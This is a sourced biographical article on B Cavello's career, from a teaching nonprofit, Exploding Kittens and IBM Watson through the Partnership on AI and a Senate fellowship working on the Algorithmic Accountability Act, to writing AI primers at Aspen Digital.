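# B Cavello's career: from the technology industry to the Partnership on AI, the US Senate and Aspen Digital

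## Education and early work: a teaching nonprofit, Exploding Kittens and IBM Watson

B Cavello, who uses they/them pronouns, is Director of Emerging Technologies at Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit policy organisation in Washington. They earned an undergraduate degree in economics and co-founded a small teaching nonprofit straight after university. They then worked for the card game company Exploding Kittens, which set a crowdfunding record in 2015, and for Watson, IBM's AI division, where they were in 2017. In 2019 they held a fellowship at Assembly, a joint MIT and Harvard program on the ethics and governance of AI. After IBM they led research at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together. By April 2021 they were advising Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon on technology policy, and they later moved from the Senate to Aspen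 Digital.

Most of this record consists of biographies that Cavello or their employers supplied. The Aspen Institute's *B Cavello*, the current official biography, shares whole sentences with the one on Cavello's own website and with TechCongress' *b Cavello*, a 2021 profile from the program that placed them in the Senate, so the three do not independently confirm one another. These biographies are reasonably good evidence for job titles and the order of jobs, but much weaker evidence for what Cavello did day to day or what resulted. They give no start or end dates for any post in this period, so the dates below come from a fundraising campaign, an award and a patent filing.

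### From economics to teaching technology

Cavello holds a Bachelor of Science in Economics from the University of Texas at Dallas. The biographies give no graduation year. Cavello has no advanced degree and, in *Meet the Fellows 2021*, an essay for TechCongress, counted this among the reasons they had never pictured themselves working in Congress.

In the same essay, Cavello traces their interest in technology to 2006, when Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, arguing about how to regulate internet traffic, described the internet as "a series of tubes". The phrase became a standing joke about how little legislators understood the internet they were regulating. Cavello took it as a sign that the country needed to know more about technology, and writes that it pushed them to learn about internet infrastructure and information security. It also "in many ways" inspired Phenomenon Media, the nonprofit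 they co-founded right after finishing university.

Phenomenon Media was an arts and education organisation with 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities. According to the biographies, its main project was an educational tool for teaching code without computers. A program is a list of exact instructions, so learners can practise writing one, following it and finding mistakes in it with cards, toys or their own movements. This avoids the cost of a computer and the distraction of learning to operate it. Cavello describes the work more broadly, as developing "toys and tools" that connected abstract technical topics to people's lives and built communities.

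The results of this work are unknown. The biographies do not name the tool, describe its parts or say how many people learned from it. They refer only to "developing" it, so it may never have been finished. They say Cavello co-founded and co-led the organisation, which implies at least one other leader, but the biographies do not name anyone else. They also do not say whether or when Phenomenon Media closed, so it may have overlapped with Cavello's next job.

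### Exploding Kittens

The business already had a very public success in *Exploding Kittens*, a card game in which players take turns drawing cards until someone draws an exploding kitten and is out, unless they hold a card that defuses it. In 2015 its creators asked for $10,000 on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to a project before the product exists. They raised $8.7 million from 219,382 backers, or about $40 a person, according to GamesBeat's *Exploring the lessons of the Exploding Kittens $8M crowdfunding campaign*.

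Technical.ly reported that the campaign's number of backers more than doubled the previous Kickstarter record, set by the 105,857 people who had paid to bring back the children's reading program *Reading Rainbow*. Most Exploding Kittens backers can only have spent modest amounts, and the company owed every one of them a game.

GamesBeat names three creators of Exploding Kittens: Elan Lee, who had recently been chief design officer at Microsoft's Xbox; Matthew Inman, who draws the online comic *The Oatmeal*; and Shane Small, a former art director at Xbox Entertainment Studios. Inman came up with the name, and much of the campaign's reach presumably came from his tens of millions of readers. Cavello was not one of the creators, and no source credits Cavello with the design of the game or the idea for the campaign.

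The biographies credit Cavello with two director posts at Exploding Kittens, one for product development and one for community. The Aspen Institute's wording, "Director of both", suggests that Cavello held them at the same time. Siegel Family Endowment's *B Cavello*, a funder's profile, gives a single title, director of product and community. None of the profiles lists the duties. At a card game company, product development would ordinarily mean turning a playable design into a finished product by testing it, revising the cards and dealing with manufacturers. Community would mean looking after the people who had paid for the game and those who played it.

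Lee's interview with GamesBeat, given about a week after the campaign closed, suggests what both jobs involved at Exploding Kittens, though it does not mention Cavello. The company had expected to make 500 decks and now had to make nearly a million on the July schedule it had already promised. The team tested the game with players on a cruise, showed them much of the artwork and adjusted it in response. On the community side, Lee said that backers needed something to do every day and someone to hear and deal with their complaints. The team had tied its stretch goals, the extras that a campaign unlocks as it grows, to achievements such as collecting 25 pictures of a bearded cat. This kept people involved without asking them for more money and made the crowd part of the entertainment.

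It is uncertain whether Cavello was there for the campaign itself. GamesBeat reported that the founders had added a fourth person to help with social media and with working out how to spend the money. That sounds somewhat like the community role, but the article doesn't name the person, so it shouldn't be assumed to be Cavello. TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2021 Congressional Innovation Fellows* makes the strongest claim, that Cavello "delivered the most-backed Kickstarter of all time". The safer reading of "delivered" is that they helped get the promised games to the backers, which was a large job because the print run had grown about two-thousandfold. This reading also fits the product development title well, whereas the contemporary coverage does not support the claim if it means that Cavello brought about the record. The announcement gives no detail of Cavello's share in the work.

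Cavello had moved to IBM by 2017. Cavello's site also lists service and pro bono work from these years, including consulting for the musical instrument maker Artiphon in 2015 and advising NASA's Frontier Development Lab, a research program that applies AI to space science, from 2016 to 2022.

### IBM Watson

IBM first used the name Watson for a computer system that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The name then became the brand for the company's commercial AI business, which sold AI to other organisations and helped them use it. Cavello was a Senior Engagement Lead there. "Engagement" in such a business means dealing with clients, so the job was to talk to organisations about what AI could do for them. The biographies do not present it as an engineering or research job.

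The sources differ on who took part in those talks. TechCongress says in one place that Cavello led strategic conversations with "world leaders" about implementing AI in the real world. In its announcement of the same fellowship class, it says Cavello led "C-suite engagement", meaning work with chief executives and other top managers. In an essay, Cavello mentions Watson implementations and the problems that companies and governments face. Together, these accounts suggest that the talks were with senior people in client organisations, some of them in the public sector. "World leaders" usually suggests presidents and prime ministers, but no source names one. The sources don't name any clients or projects either, so readers can't check what the conversations led to.

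In 2017, while at IBM, Cavello received the company's LGBT+ "Out Role Model" recognition for championing diversity and inclusion inside and outside the firm. In October 2018 IBM filed a patent application that appears to be the source of the claim in Cavello's biography that they "patented a spooky authentication technique".

The biographies do not identify that patent, but it is probably *User authentication by emotional response* (Shattuck, Cavello and colleagues, 2021), US patent 11,115,409 B2, because the surname, employer and subject all match. IBM, which owns the patent, applied for it on 18 October 2018. The patent office granted it on 7 September 2021, after Cavello had left for the Partnership on AI and then for Congress. Cavello is one of six named inventors, with Susannah Shattuck, Barak Krakauer, Ryan R. Anderson, Al Chakra and Hugh G. Kohl, and the record does not show what each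 contributed.

Authentication checks that a person using a device is who they claim to be. Most methods rely on something the person knows (such as a password), something they carry (such as a phone) or a physical feature (such as a fingerprint). Shattuck and colleagues' patent uses the person's emotions. One or more processors first detect the user's emotional state in real time. This provides a baseline for measuring a reaction, since people's moods vary from day to day. The title mentions an emotional response, which implies that the user reacts to something and the system judges identity by the reaction. A successful check activates an "access mechanism" that lets the user in. Two of the patent's classification codes are for neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, which would be a natural tool for recognising emotions.

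The idea is appealing because people can be tricked into giving away a password but can't easily hand over a feeling. The "spooky" part is that the device has to read its owner's emotions to check identity. Reactions also change as people get used to things, which might make such a lock unreliable. A granted patent means that an examiner accepted the invention as new and not obvious, but IBM need not have built it, and none of Cavello's biographies mentions a product.

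Cavello also ran a machine learning study group with coworkers, which they describe in the second part of a series called *How to get into AI policy*. *Posts*, the dated index of Cavello's website, lists that part under 7 January 2024, but the group met at an earlier job. That job could have been at IBM, where Cavello, who has an economics degree, was explaining AI to clients and had good reason to study it. It could also have been at the Partnership on AI, and the biographies don't mention the group.

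Cavello writes only briefly about what they learned at Watson. They say the work showed them the many challenges that companies and governments face in adapting to technological change, along with the possible benefits and harms of AI. The emphasis on adapting suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the habits and staff of the organisation taking up a system, which someone in a client-facing job would be well placed to see. But Cavello gives no example, and the passage comes from an essay introducing them as a new fellow, so it is better evidence of how they came to understand the job than of what happened in it.

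The essay's second scene from Congress is from April 2018, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to explain to the Senate how a free service makes money: "Senator, we run ads." Cavello saw the same lack of understanding as in the "tubes" remark twelve years earlier, and writes that it strengthened their wish to help govern technology. They took what they had learned at Watson to the Partnership on AI.

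## Research with companies and civil society at the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI publishes research and guidance on how organisations should build and use AI. According to its 2020 annual report, it started with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Cavello joined the Partnership from IBM, one of these original funders.

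In 2020 the Partnership had 98 member organisations, which it calls Partners: 52 nonprofits, 26 academic institutions, 17 companies and three media organisations. Although companies were a small minority of the members, seven of the thirteen directors listed on its 2021 staff page, *Meet the Team*, came from the founding companies.

The Partnership has no power over its members, so a company can ignore a recommendation it dislikes and a union can refuse to help with a paper it finds too soft. The Partnership therefore relies on multi-stakeholder research, which companies, civil society groups, academics and others with an interest in the result plan and review together. The *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) states the rule that Partners "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate". Two of the Partnership's publications on labour also carry a notice that they do not represent the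 views of any particular member. The notice makes it easier for organisations that disagree to work on the same text, but it also means no company has promised to do what the text recommends.

### Cavello's job

Cavello was at the Partnership by March 2019, when the Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2019 Assembly Cohort* (2019) listed them as Program Lead. They were still there in the summer of 2020. Later biographies, such as Aspen Digital's, call them "Research Program Lead". The difference is small, since a June 2020 biography already describes Cavello as leading research.

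Cavello's job seems to have narrowed over time. The Berkman Klein Center's *2019 Assembly Fellowship* describes it as leading projects across the Partnership's "Thematic Pillars", six headings that ranged from safety-critical AI to AI for social good. By June 2020, Cavello's biography named fairness, transparency and AI's effect on labour. In 2021, TechCongress's introduction of Cavello mentioned only the labour and economic work. No source dates these changes, and the subjects probably overlapped.

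In their essay for TechCongress, Cavello describes leading research with people at Google, Microsoft, Facebook, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions. Cavello says the work taught them to translate between contexts and to run conversations "across philosophical and professional divides".

In February 2020, for example, the Partnership held a workshop on explainable AI, meaning methods that show why a system produced a given output. Interviews the year before had found that most such tools served engineers debugging a model, not the people the model affected. The Partnership put developers, designers, policymakers and lawyers into mixed groups of five or six, each with a staff member to guide the discussion. The groups brought their own definitions of "explainability", but most of these referred to the setting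 in which people use a model, the people it affects and the purpose of the explanation. The Partnership doesn't say which staff members led the groups, so it is unclear whether Cavello was one of them.

### The Assembly fellowship

In the spring of 2019 Cavello also took part in Assembly, a program that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran with the MIT Media Lab. That year's seventeen participants came from companies, universities, civil society and government. They included an engineering program manager at Google, an ethicist at DeepMind, a Navy SEAL officer and the director of the Open Data Charter. The program opened on 11 March with two weeks of learning, team-building and developing ideas, after which the teams had twelve weeks to build something with help from staff and an advisory board.

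Jonathan Zittrain, the Harvard law professor who launched Assembly in 2017, explained the reasoning in the Berkman Klein Center's *Inside The R&D Of AI Ethics* (2019). He said that questions about ethics and technology had moved from universities to industry, and that companies often had better data than academics did. The Partnership started from much the same premise. But Assembly could finish a project in fourteen weeks because it had a fixed end date and needed agreement only within a small team.

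Cavello's project was "Surveillance State of the Union", a pun on the US president's annual address to Congress. The title suggests a review of how far surveillance had spread. Cavello's biographies mention only the fellowship, not the other team members or what the team found or built.

### A game about putting principles into practice

The project "Closing Gaps in Responsible AI" is the clearest example of Partnership work under Cavello's own name. By 2020 many organisations had adopted ethical principles for AI, but little had been written about the experience of applying them. Cavello (2020), in *PAI Launches Interactive Project To Put Ethical AI Principles into Practice*, argued that people trying to apply them often lacked resources and support from their own institutions. Even in organisations that had made responsible AI a priority, the steps from principle to practice were unclear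 or incomplete. The project aimed to find out what information and resources these people needed.

Its first phase was an interactive game in which players imagined problems, named the resources they wished they had, offered strategies and rated proposals for impact and feasibility. A user of the Humane Tech Community forum described the order of play in *Closing gaps in Responsible AI*. Players first named gaps and scored those that others had named, then saw some of those gaps and suggested ways to close them.

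The game was open to official ethics teams, employees who had taken up the subject on their own, activists and policymakers. Everyone played anonymously, so employees could report, without risking their jobs, that managers were ignoring the ethics team. But anonymity also makes the answers hard to interpret, because a common complaint might come from fifty companies or from one department. The players were also volunteers, so the game would have missed people with no interest in AI ethics, who may be the larger obstacle.

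Cavello's post launched the game, so it contains no results, and their later biographies don't mention the project. The byline shows that Cavello announced the project but not whether they designed the game, though their background at a card game company makes their involvement unsurprising.

The fairness and transparency research is harder to attribute. The Partnership on AI's blog for that winter lists a post on ABOUT ML, the organization's main project on documenting machine learning systems, under Jingying Yang's name and a post on explainable AI under "PAI Staff".

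### Research on AI and workers

The Partnership's working group on AI, labour and the economy, later called an expert group, produced two substantial labour publications. Neither names Cavello in its acknowledgements. They show the kind of research Cavello's program produced but are not evidence of Cavello's own contribution.

The first was a set of case studies, which the group summarised in the Partnership on AI's *AI, Labor, and Economy Case Study Compendium Synthesis*. The group wanted to know how adopting AI affects a company's productivity and workers. It drew up a list of more than 100 candidate organisations, chose three and studied them over six months in late 2018 and early 2019. Cavello may have joined the Partnership after the work began.

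| Company | Use of AI | Gain the company reported | Effect on workers | People interviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tata Steel Europe, Netherlands | Improving steel production | About 13 percent higher operating earnings | No job cuts; some staff retrained in data science | 10 |
| Axis Bank, India | Customer service chatbot | More customer queries handled with fewer agents | Fewer agents at an outside contractor | 5 |
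| Zymergen, United States | Choosing experiments on microbes | Ten times as many experiments; projects of 3–5 years instead of 8–10 | Core science teams half the usual size, with more support staff | 10 |

The group's practical lessons were to secure support from both managers and workers, to involve experienced staff early and to use models that people can understand. Tata Steel, for instance, held "office hours" where plant operators could question the data scientists.

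The group lists "no reported layoffs to date" among its common findings, yet it also says it saw direct workforce reductions in one case, at Axis Bank. Both statements can be true because the bank had outsourced its customer service, so the cuts fell on a contractor's team and would not appear in a count of the bank's own employees.

The Partnership on AI acknowledges serious weaknesses in the evidence. The companies reported the gains themselves, and all three changed other processes at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from AI. Companies with a success to report were probably also more willing to take part. The group interviewed mostly managers and technical staff, and no steel plant operators, customer service agents or lab technicians, so the studies show how managers introduced AI but contain little about what it was like to work under it. The consulting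 firm McKinsey, one of the co-authors, was also an investor in Zymergen.

The second publication, *Framework for Promoting Workforce Well-being in the AI-Integrated Workplace*, paid more attention to that side. The group reviewed existing research, divided well-being into six parts, and considered how AI might affect each: human rights, physical, financial, intellectual and emotional well-being, and a sense of purpose. A system that tracks and rates employees, for example, can push them to work longer hours, especially when their pay depends on the rating. Software can also remind people to take breaks, but someone has to decide which behaviour counts as healthy, and workers may not know that a system is steering them.

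The group advised employers to respect human rights first, train people before they work with AI systems, keep clear human control over those systems and act on what workers report. It also supplied discussion questions and a survey that employers could use to ask workers how AI was affecting them. The survey partly fills the gap left by the case studies.

The framework took more than two years to prepare. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *All in the Service of Humanity* dates the start of the work to the spring of 2018. Academics, companies, unions and civil society groups gave further comments at a workshop with the Ford Foundation in August 2019, when Cavello was on the staff. *Introducing a Framework for Promoting Workforce Well-being in an AI-integrated Workplace* (Hickok, 2020) launched it on 27 August 2020. Elonnai Hickok, who co-chaired the expert group, worked for the Centre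 for Internet and Society in India, a Partner organisation. The group described the framework as "not meant to be prescriptive". The acknowledgements also thank Christina Colclough, who had been at UNI Global Union. Cavello recalls working with that organisation, which makes Colclough a plausible but weak link to Cavello.

Cavello's public talks in 2020 are better evidence of their part in the labour work. In June they appeared with two colleagues, Katya Klinova and Jonathan Stray, at an event held by RadicalxChange, a nonprofit interested in new economic and political institutions. In *Better Metrics, Shared Prosperity*, Cavello, Klinova and Stray (2020) presented a research agenda for designing AI that expands workers' economic opportunities, a field they described as largely missing. The three also presented a project called "What Are You Optimizing For?". Many AI systems are designed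 to maximise a number, such as clicks or hours watched, and the project looked for ways to make such systems measure and optimise for human outcomes like well-being too. Klinova led the labour research programs and Stray specialised in the metrics, so Cavello was one of several people responsible for this work.

On 23 July Cavello gave a talk called "Beyond the Future of Work" at a weekly online salon run by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. The salon left plenty of time for discussion in small groups. The institute's page for the talk has a biography of Cavello but no summary of the argument. Cavello may have argued, as the Partnership's labour program did in 2020, that people can choose what kind of work AI creates instead of simply forecasting how many jobs it will destroy. This is a guess based on the talk's title and the research agenda from the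 month before.

### "It's up to policymakers"

Cavello left the Partnership frustrated, mainly with the government. They write that they met many well-meaning people who wanted better technology, but that the government was not acting quickly or strategically enough. It "almost became a joke", they say, that every conversation ended with someone saying that "really, it's up to policymakers" to act.

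It makes sense for conversations to end there, because a company that gives up a profitable but harmful practice may lose business to a competitor that keeps it, whereas a law applies to both. The conclusion is also convenient for companies, since it lets them agree there is a problem and wait for someone else to solve it. Cavello does not say which of these reasons they heard more often.

Access Now, a digital rights group, placed more of the blame on the companies when it resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically.

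Before that resignation, the Partnership had made the case for its approach in its report for 2019. Its executive director, Terah Lyons, argued that AI developers have a special obligation to change how they design and use the technology, and that they need advice from other disciplines and from the people affected. This is a reasonable argument for including companies, since they can change a product long before a legislature passes a law. But it doesn't answer the complaint that the companies listened and then carried on as before. The Partnership's publications and workshops can't settle that question either, because they don't show what its members did with the work.

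The Partnership has since moved towards collecting the missing evidence. Its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) announced a public tracker of what organisations are doing and an independent annual assessment of whether those actions produce real-world results.

Some of the Partnership's work in Cavello's time was aimed at governments. In 2019 it called for algorithmic risk scores to meet minimum requirements before US courts continued using them. In April 2020 it objected when Attorney General William Barr told federal prisons to consider such a score in deciding which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. It warned that racial bias in the underlying data would probably worsen racial disparities. In both cases the Partnership could only advise the public officials who made the decisions. Cavello's next job was in a US senator's office.

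## Advising Senator Ron Wyden as a TechCongress fellow

Travis Moore founded TechCongress, the nonprofit that placed Cavello in the Senate, because he had once needed technical help as a congressional aide. In 2013 he was working for Representative Henry Waxman, and the House was about to vote on a cybersecurity bill. Moore wanted to know what it meant for a company to anonymise data, but he found nobody on the congressional staff who could tell him, so he asked a tech company's lobbyist. In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, Moore (2021) estimated that fewer than twenty of Congress's nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology. The estimate is rough, and Moore's organisation supplies such staff, but even if the true number were five times higher, most members of Congress would have had no technologist on their staff.

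### How the fellowship works

The Congressional Innovation Fellowship places technologists in congressional offices as advisers. Fellows in Cavello's class served for about a year. Applications for that class closed on 3 September 2020, according to TechCongress' *Applications are open for the 2021 Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. TechCongress' *Our Mission* gives the most detailed terms from the period. It describes the class before Cavello's, but the terms for 2021 were probably much the same.

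TechCongress looked for applicants with some technical ability and at least five years of work or postgraduate study. It did not require a computer science degree, and it told applicants that having no background in law or public policy was an advantage. It removed names and other identifying details from the applications. An independent board then selected fellows, considering both their technical ability and their skill at explaining technology to nonspecialists. Moore testified that 865 technologists had applied to TechCongress's programs over the previous year. Few applicants could become fellows, since the 2021 fellowship class had six members, although the 865 include applicants to its other programs.

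Fellows began with two weeks of orientation. They learned about procedure and budgeting in the first week and visited universities, civil society groups and technology companies in the second. They then interviewed with congressional offices and chose one. Fellows in the 2019 class averaged more than seven offers each, so they could choose an office based on the subjects it worked on.

Once there, a fellow reported to a senior staffer and did much the same work as regular staff: briefing the member, researching and writing legislation, preparing hearings and building coalitions with outside groups. The post ran from January to December, with an optional extra month for writing about the experience and looking for a job. TechCongress paid a stipend of $82,400 a year, up to $400 a month towards health insurance, and up to $2,500 each for relocation and travel. It has since divided the fellowship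 by experience, and for the 2027 class it advertised $100,600 for mid-career fellows and the equivalent of $78,000 a year for early-career ones (TechCongress, 2026).

TechCongress tells applicants in *Application & Fellowship Resources* that fellows rarely get a bill passed during their term, and that it judges success more by what they learn. It is reasonable to judge Cavello's year the same way.

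### Why Cavello applied

Cavello had left the Partnership on AI frustrated that the government was slow on technology. In their April 2021 essay, Cavello argues that the government needs enough technical expertise and enough capacity to use it if it is to lead on technology. They did not want to "sit by the sidelines" and wish the government were better equipped.

Cavello had nevertheless "all but written off government work" because they lacked an advanced degree, were nonbinary and had worked for a company with "Exploding" in its name. The rest of the class shows why lacking an advanced degree might have worried them. According to TechCongress's announcement, three of the other five fellows had doctorates and a fourth was finishing a master's.

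Cavello later made their application public on their website, which lists "TechCongress 2021 application answers" under 5 September 2021, well into the fellowship. It also lists their Assembly application answers under August 2020. TechCongress now asks applicants for an essay on their qualifications, another on their motivation and a memo on technology policy. Successful answers like Cavello's are most useful to applicants who don't know a former fellow they could ask.

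### Work in Wyden's office

*Where They're Serving*, TechCongress' announcement of the offices the fellows had chosen, lists Cavello's subjects with Wyden as privacy, labour, algorithmic accountability and disability rights. The Aspen Institute's current biography adds internet governance and omits labour and disability rights, perhaps to save space.

The list is close to what Cavello had hoped for. In their essay, they named health and disability justice, security and privacy, shared prosperity, and the environment as the issues that mattered to them. Only the environment has no obvious match in their work for Wyden, and TechCongress had told applicants for the previous class that climate and energy usually fell outside its scope. The public sources do not identify any memo, letter or hearing that Cavello worked on, and the only account of their daily work is the general description of a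 fellow's duties.

Wyden's office had already hosted a TechCongress fellow, Christopher Soghoian, in 2017, according to the class lists in TechCongress' *June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. No source gives the day or month Cavello left, but it was probably around the end of 2021. The lists include Cavello only in the 2021 class and show a new fellow, Maia Hamin, with Wyden in the January 2022 class.

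Cavello does not appear to have joined the congressional staff after the fellowship. The Aspen Institute says that Cavello advised Wyden "through" the fellowship, and none of Cavello's biographies mentions a later staff post. A successor's arrival does not prove that Cavello had left, because congressional offices sometimes hire their fellows. By the end of 2025, 35 of TechCongress's more than 130 fellows had moved into full-time congressional jobs.

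### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Among the subjects Cavello worked on, algorithmic accountability has the clearest public record. It means making organisations examine, disclose and answer for the effects of automated systems used in decisions about people. Wyden, Senator Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, but it stalled in committee. Tech Brew's *The Algorithmic Accountability Act is back* (2022) reported that they rewrote it after consulting experts and advocacy groups. They introduced the new version on 3 February 2022. According to *The Algorithmic Accountability Act and the Future of Algorithmic Regulation* (2022), the rewrite was partly meant to clarify which algorithms and companies the bill covered. The 2023 and 2025 versions keep the same basic design.

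Suppose an online finance company uses software to decide who gets a loan. (A bank would be a poor example because the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, which would enforce the bill, has no general authority over banks.) The company might train the software on its record of past applications, as in the lending example in Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. If the company's loan officers used to turn down reliable borrowers from certain neighbourhoods, the software could learn to do the same.

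The bill covers decisions about lending. It also covers decisions about education, employment, utilities, health care, housing, legal services and similarly consequential matters, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that endorses the bill. The lender would be subject to the bill if it took in more than $50 million a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, or if it held data on enough people.

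Before using the software, the lender would have to carry out an impact assessment, a documented study of how the software performs and whom it may harm. It would also have to keep assessing the software's loan decisions afterwards. The study would record where the data came from, how the company tested the software and whether it worked worse for some groups than others. According to AGORA's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), the lender would also have to consult people with a stake in the software and reduce any serious harm it was likely to cause.

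For example, if the tests showed that the software refused older applicants twice as often as younger ones with similar finances, the company would have to record the gap and try to reduce it. But it might struggle to say how many of those refusals were mistakes, because a lender only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them.

ModernAction's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* explains that the FTC would receive a summary report before the lender started using the system and at least once a year after that. The public would see less, through a yearly FTC report on trends and a searchable repository. Courthouse News' *Senate Dems eye new AI transparency regs* reported that consumers could use the repository to look up how companies use AI to make decisions. A rejected applicant might learn there that the lender used automated decisions, but would probably not find out why they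 were refused.

The bill would also fund 75 more FTC staff and give the agency a new Bureau of Technology, which Hendrix (2022) describes in *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act*.

### Cavello's part in the bill

The best evidence of Cavello's involvement comes from TechCongress's account of its January 2026 orientation for new fellows. Cavello spoke to them by video about algorithmic accountability, which TechCongress (2026) describes as a legislative effort they "supported" during their term. The subject and dates fit the 2022 bill, since Wyden was its lead Senate sponsor and its drafters were probably revising it while Cavello was in his office. But "supported" could mean drafting sections, talking to advocacy groups or writing background memos. Cavello's work at the Partnership had prepared them well for the consultations, but no source says that Cavello ran the consultations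 or wrote any of the bill.

Several other people could also claim some credit for the 2022 bill. Hakan Seyalıoğlu, a fellow in the same class, worked on algorithm issues for Senator Ben Ray Luján, who cosponsored it. Ro Encarnacion joined Clarke's office as a fellow in the January 2022 class, shortly before the bill came out. All these offices also had permanent staff.

Cavello kept backing the bill after the fellowship. They published "Algorithmic Accountability from 10,000ft" on 15 August 2023 and "Why I'm (still) hyped about the Algorithmic Accountability Act" on 17 September. The sponsors reintroduced the bill four days later. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 Summary*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, argues for the bill mainly on the grounds that people lack information. Consumers and regulators can't see where companies use automated systems for important decisions, so they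 can't hold those companies to account, and companies need clear instructions on what a proper assessment involves.

### Objections and present status

The main objection is that the bill puts an unfair burden on automated decisions. In *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, New (2019) argued that the original version held algorithms to a different standard from humans. A lender that replaced its loan officers with software would have to study the software for bias, even though it had not been required to study the loan officers. New also argued that the bill reflected a misunderstanding of how companies develop software, which is not a linear process, and that it covered only large firms even though small ones could do just as much harm.

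Wyden's office replies to the general complaint about burden by calling the bill a "targeted response" that avoids new agencies, licensing and broad new kinds of liability. That is fair but doesn't address the double standard. A better answer is that one faulty program can make the same mistake on every application a lender receives, whereas loan officers make different mistakes. The requirement to keep assessing systems after deployment partly meets New's point about software development. The exemption for small firms is harder to defend on grounds of harm and makes sense mainly as a way to keep costs down.

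Other critics think assessments require too little of companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that audits of algorithms leave most of the work of accountability to those with the fewest resources. It also notes that industry has taken a leading role in developing these audits. Under the bill, the lender would test its own software and write its own summary, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on whether the FTC's new staff had the time and skill to challenge it. *The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence* (Mökander, Juneja and colleagues, 2024) describes the bill as a pragmatic way to balance the benefits and risks of automated decisions, with room for improvement.

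None of the four versions has become law. Wyden introduced the latest, S. 2164, on 25 June 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day. LegisLetter's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2026) showed no further action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Advice on getting into AI policy

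Cavello has also written *How to get into AI policy*, a five-post guide for people who want to do this kind of work. Four of the posts are from January 2024 and the last is from January 2025. The first step in the guide is to name a specific problem, because "AI policy" is too broad to work on. A question such as how lenders should test their software leads to a particular agency, a group of companies and a bill.

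The next step is to learn in public, as Cavello did by running a machine learning study group with coworkers and later posting the application answers. Someone who learns this way gets corrections from people who know more and becomes known to them.

Cavello then advises readers to support other people's work and join existing efforts. Cavello's year in the Senate is a good example, because the Algorithmic Accountability Act was already about two years old when they arrived. The last step is to help those who follow, and Cavello still mentors incoming congressional fellows.

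The series also includes a warning about hidden job markets, in which employers fill posts through personal contacts before outsiders hear of them. Congress has long had this problem. Moore told the House committee that he got his first internship there in 2004 through his father, who had worked in the Senate. He also objected to job advertisements that don't name the hiring office, since only people with connections can work out which office it is. Learning in public may help an outsider get noticed, but it takes spare time, which people who can't afford an unpaid internship may not have.

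Cavello also warns that whoever pays for policy work can influence which problems get attention and who can afford to work on them. That concern applies to the fellowship itself, because an outside nonprofit paid Cavello while they advised a senator. TechCongress required fellows to disclose their financial interests and sign a statement that they had no conflict of interest. Moore wanted Congress to go further and keep a public register of fellows paid with outside money, listing the amount and original source of each fellow's funding.

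## Directing emerging technologies at Aspen Digital

Cavello probably joined Aspen Digital in 2022. No source gives a start date, but their Senate fellowship ended around the end of 2021, and they seem to have arrived before ChatGPT led to a surge in AI coverage in the winter of 2022–23. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Raising the Bar on AI Reporting*, a 2023 interview, their colleague Eleanor Tursman recalls that Cavello came with the idea of writing digestible guides to complicated technical topics. The team was already working on AI when the surge began.

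Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's nonpartisan program on technology and information, brings together people from industry, government and civil society on subjects such as cybersecurity, elections and the future of news. Foundations fund Cavello's team, which works on emerging technologies. In its review of 2024, Aspen Digital (2025) thanked six funders: Siegel Family Endowment, the Center for Responsible Innovation and the Patrick J. McGovern, Knight, Rockefeller and Ford foundations. None of them is an AI company, but Cavello's warning about funders' influence on policy work applies to foundations too.

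The team describes its work as cultivating "AI-ready publics" and "public-ready AI". The first aim is to help people understand AI well enough to take part in decisions about it. The second is to change what AI developers build so that it serves the public's actual needs.

### Plain-language primers

In June 2023 Aspen Digital released three primers for journalists: an introduction to AI, an introduction to generative AI and a guide to finding experts. According to Cavello, journalists had asked for them. The team began by interviewing reporters who had never written about AI, several of whom said they would turn down such a story because it was too intimidating. It then held two dinners for 13 AI experts and people from 28 publications. The reporters wanted definitions they could copy, placed in the sentences where they were needed instead of in a glossary at the end.

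The primers advise against writing about software as if it were a person. Cavello's example is the claim that an algorithm fired 500 workers. Managers fired them, perhaps using an algorithm, and the usual wording hides who made the decision. Cavello's work on algorithmic accountability reflects the same concern throughout.

Cavello said in 2023 that success would mean journalists naming the primers when asked where they get information, news stories using the primers' language, and people arguing in public about what the primers left out. There is some evidence of the first. By early 2025, Aspen Digital had seen the primers in nonprofit blogs, academic articles on journalism, Spanish-language news outlets, classrooms and Congress. It gave no readership figures, and nobody seems to have checked whether reporters now write about AI differently.

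Aspen Digital has widened the intended audience of its *Emerging Tech Primers* to include policymakers, social scientists and affected communities. The team has also added a primer on benchmarks, which Cavello wrote with five co-authors.

### A handbook of legal definitions

A law about AI usually has to define AI. If the definition is too narrow, companies can avoid the law by changing a technical detail, and if it is too broad, the law covers ordinary software. The handbook *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) compares the most influential definitions to help legislative staff, regulators, advocates and lawyers. Cavello edited it with Tursman and Nicholas Garcia, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

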